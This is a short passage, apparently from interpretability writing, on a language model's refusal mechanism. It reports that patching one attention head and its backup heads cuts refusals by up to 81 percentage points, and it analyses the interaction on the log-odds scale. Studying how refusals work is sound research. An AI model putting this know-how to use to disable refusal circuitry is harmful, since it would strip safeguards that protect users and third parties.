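If the other tests also succeed, the researcher can say that the model normally uses this head to refuse requests like these. The head isn't the only mechanism, because the model still refuses 70% of them without the head's usual signal. Replacing the head lowers refusals by 26 percentage points and replacing the backups lowers them by 6, but replacing both lowers them by 81. The joint effect is also larger than the sum of the separate effects on the log-odds scale (4.9 versus 3.3), so the percentage scale doesn't explain the interaction. The backups therefore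 matter much more once the head's signal is gone, and the refusals that remain after both replacements must depend on something else.
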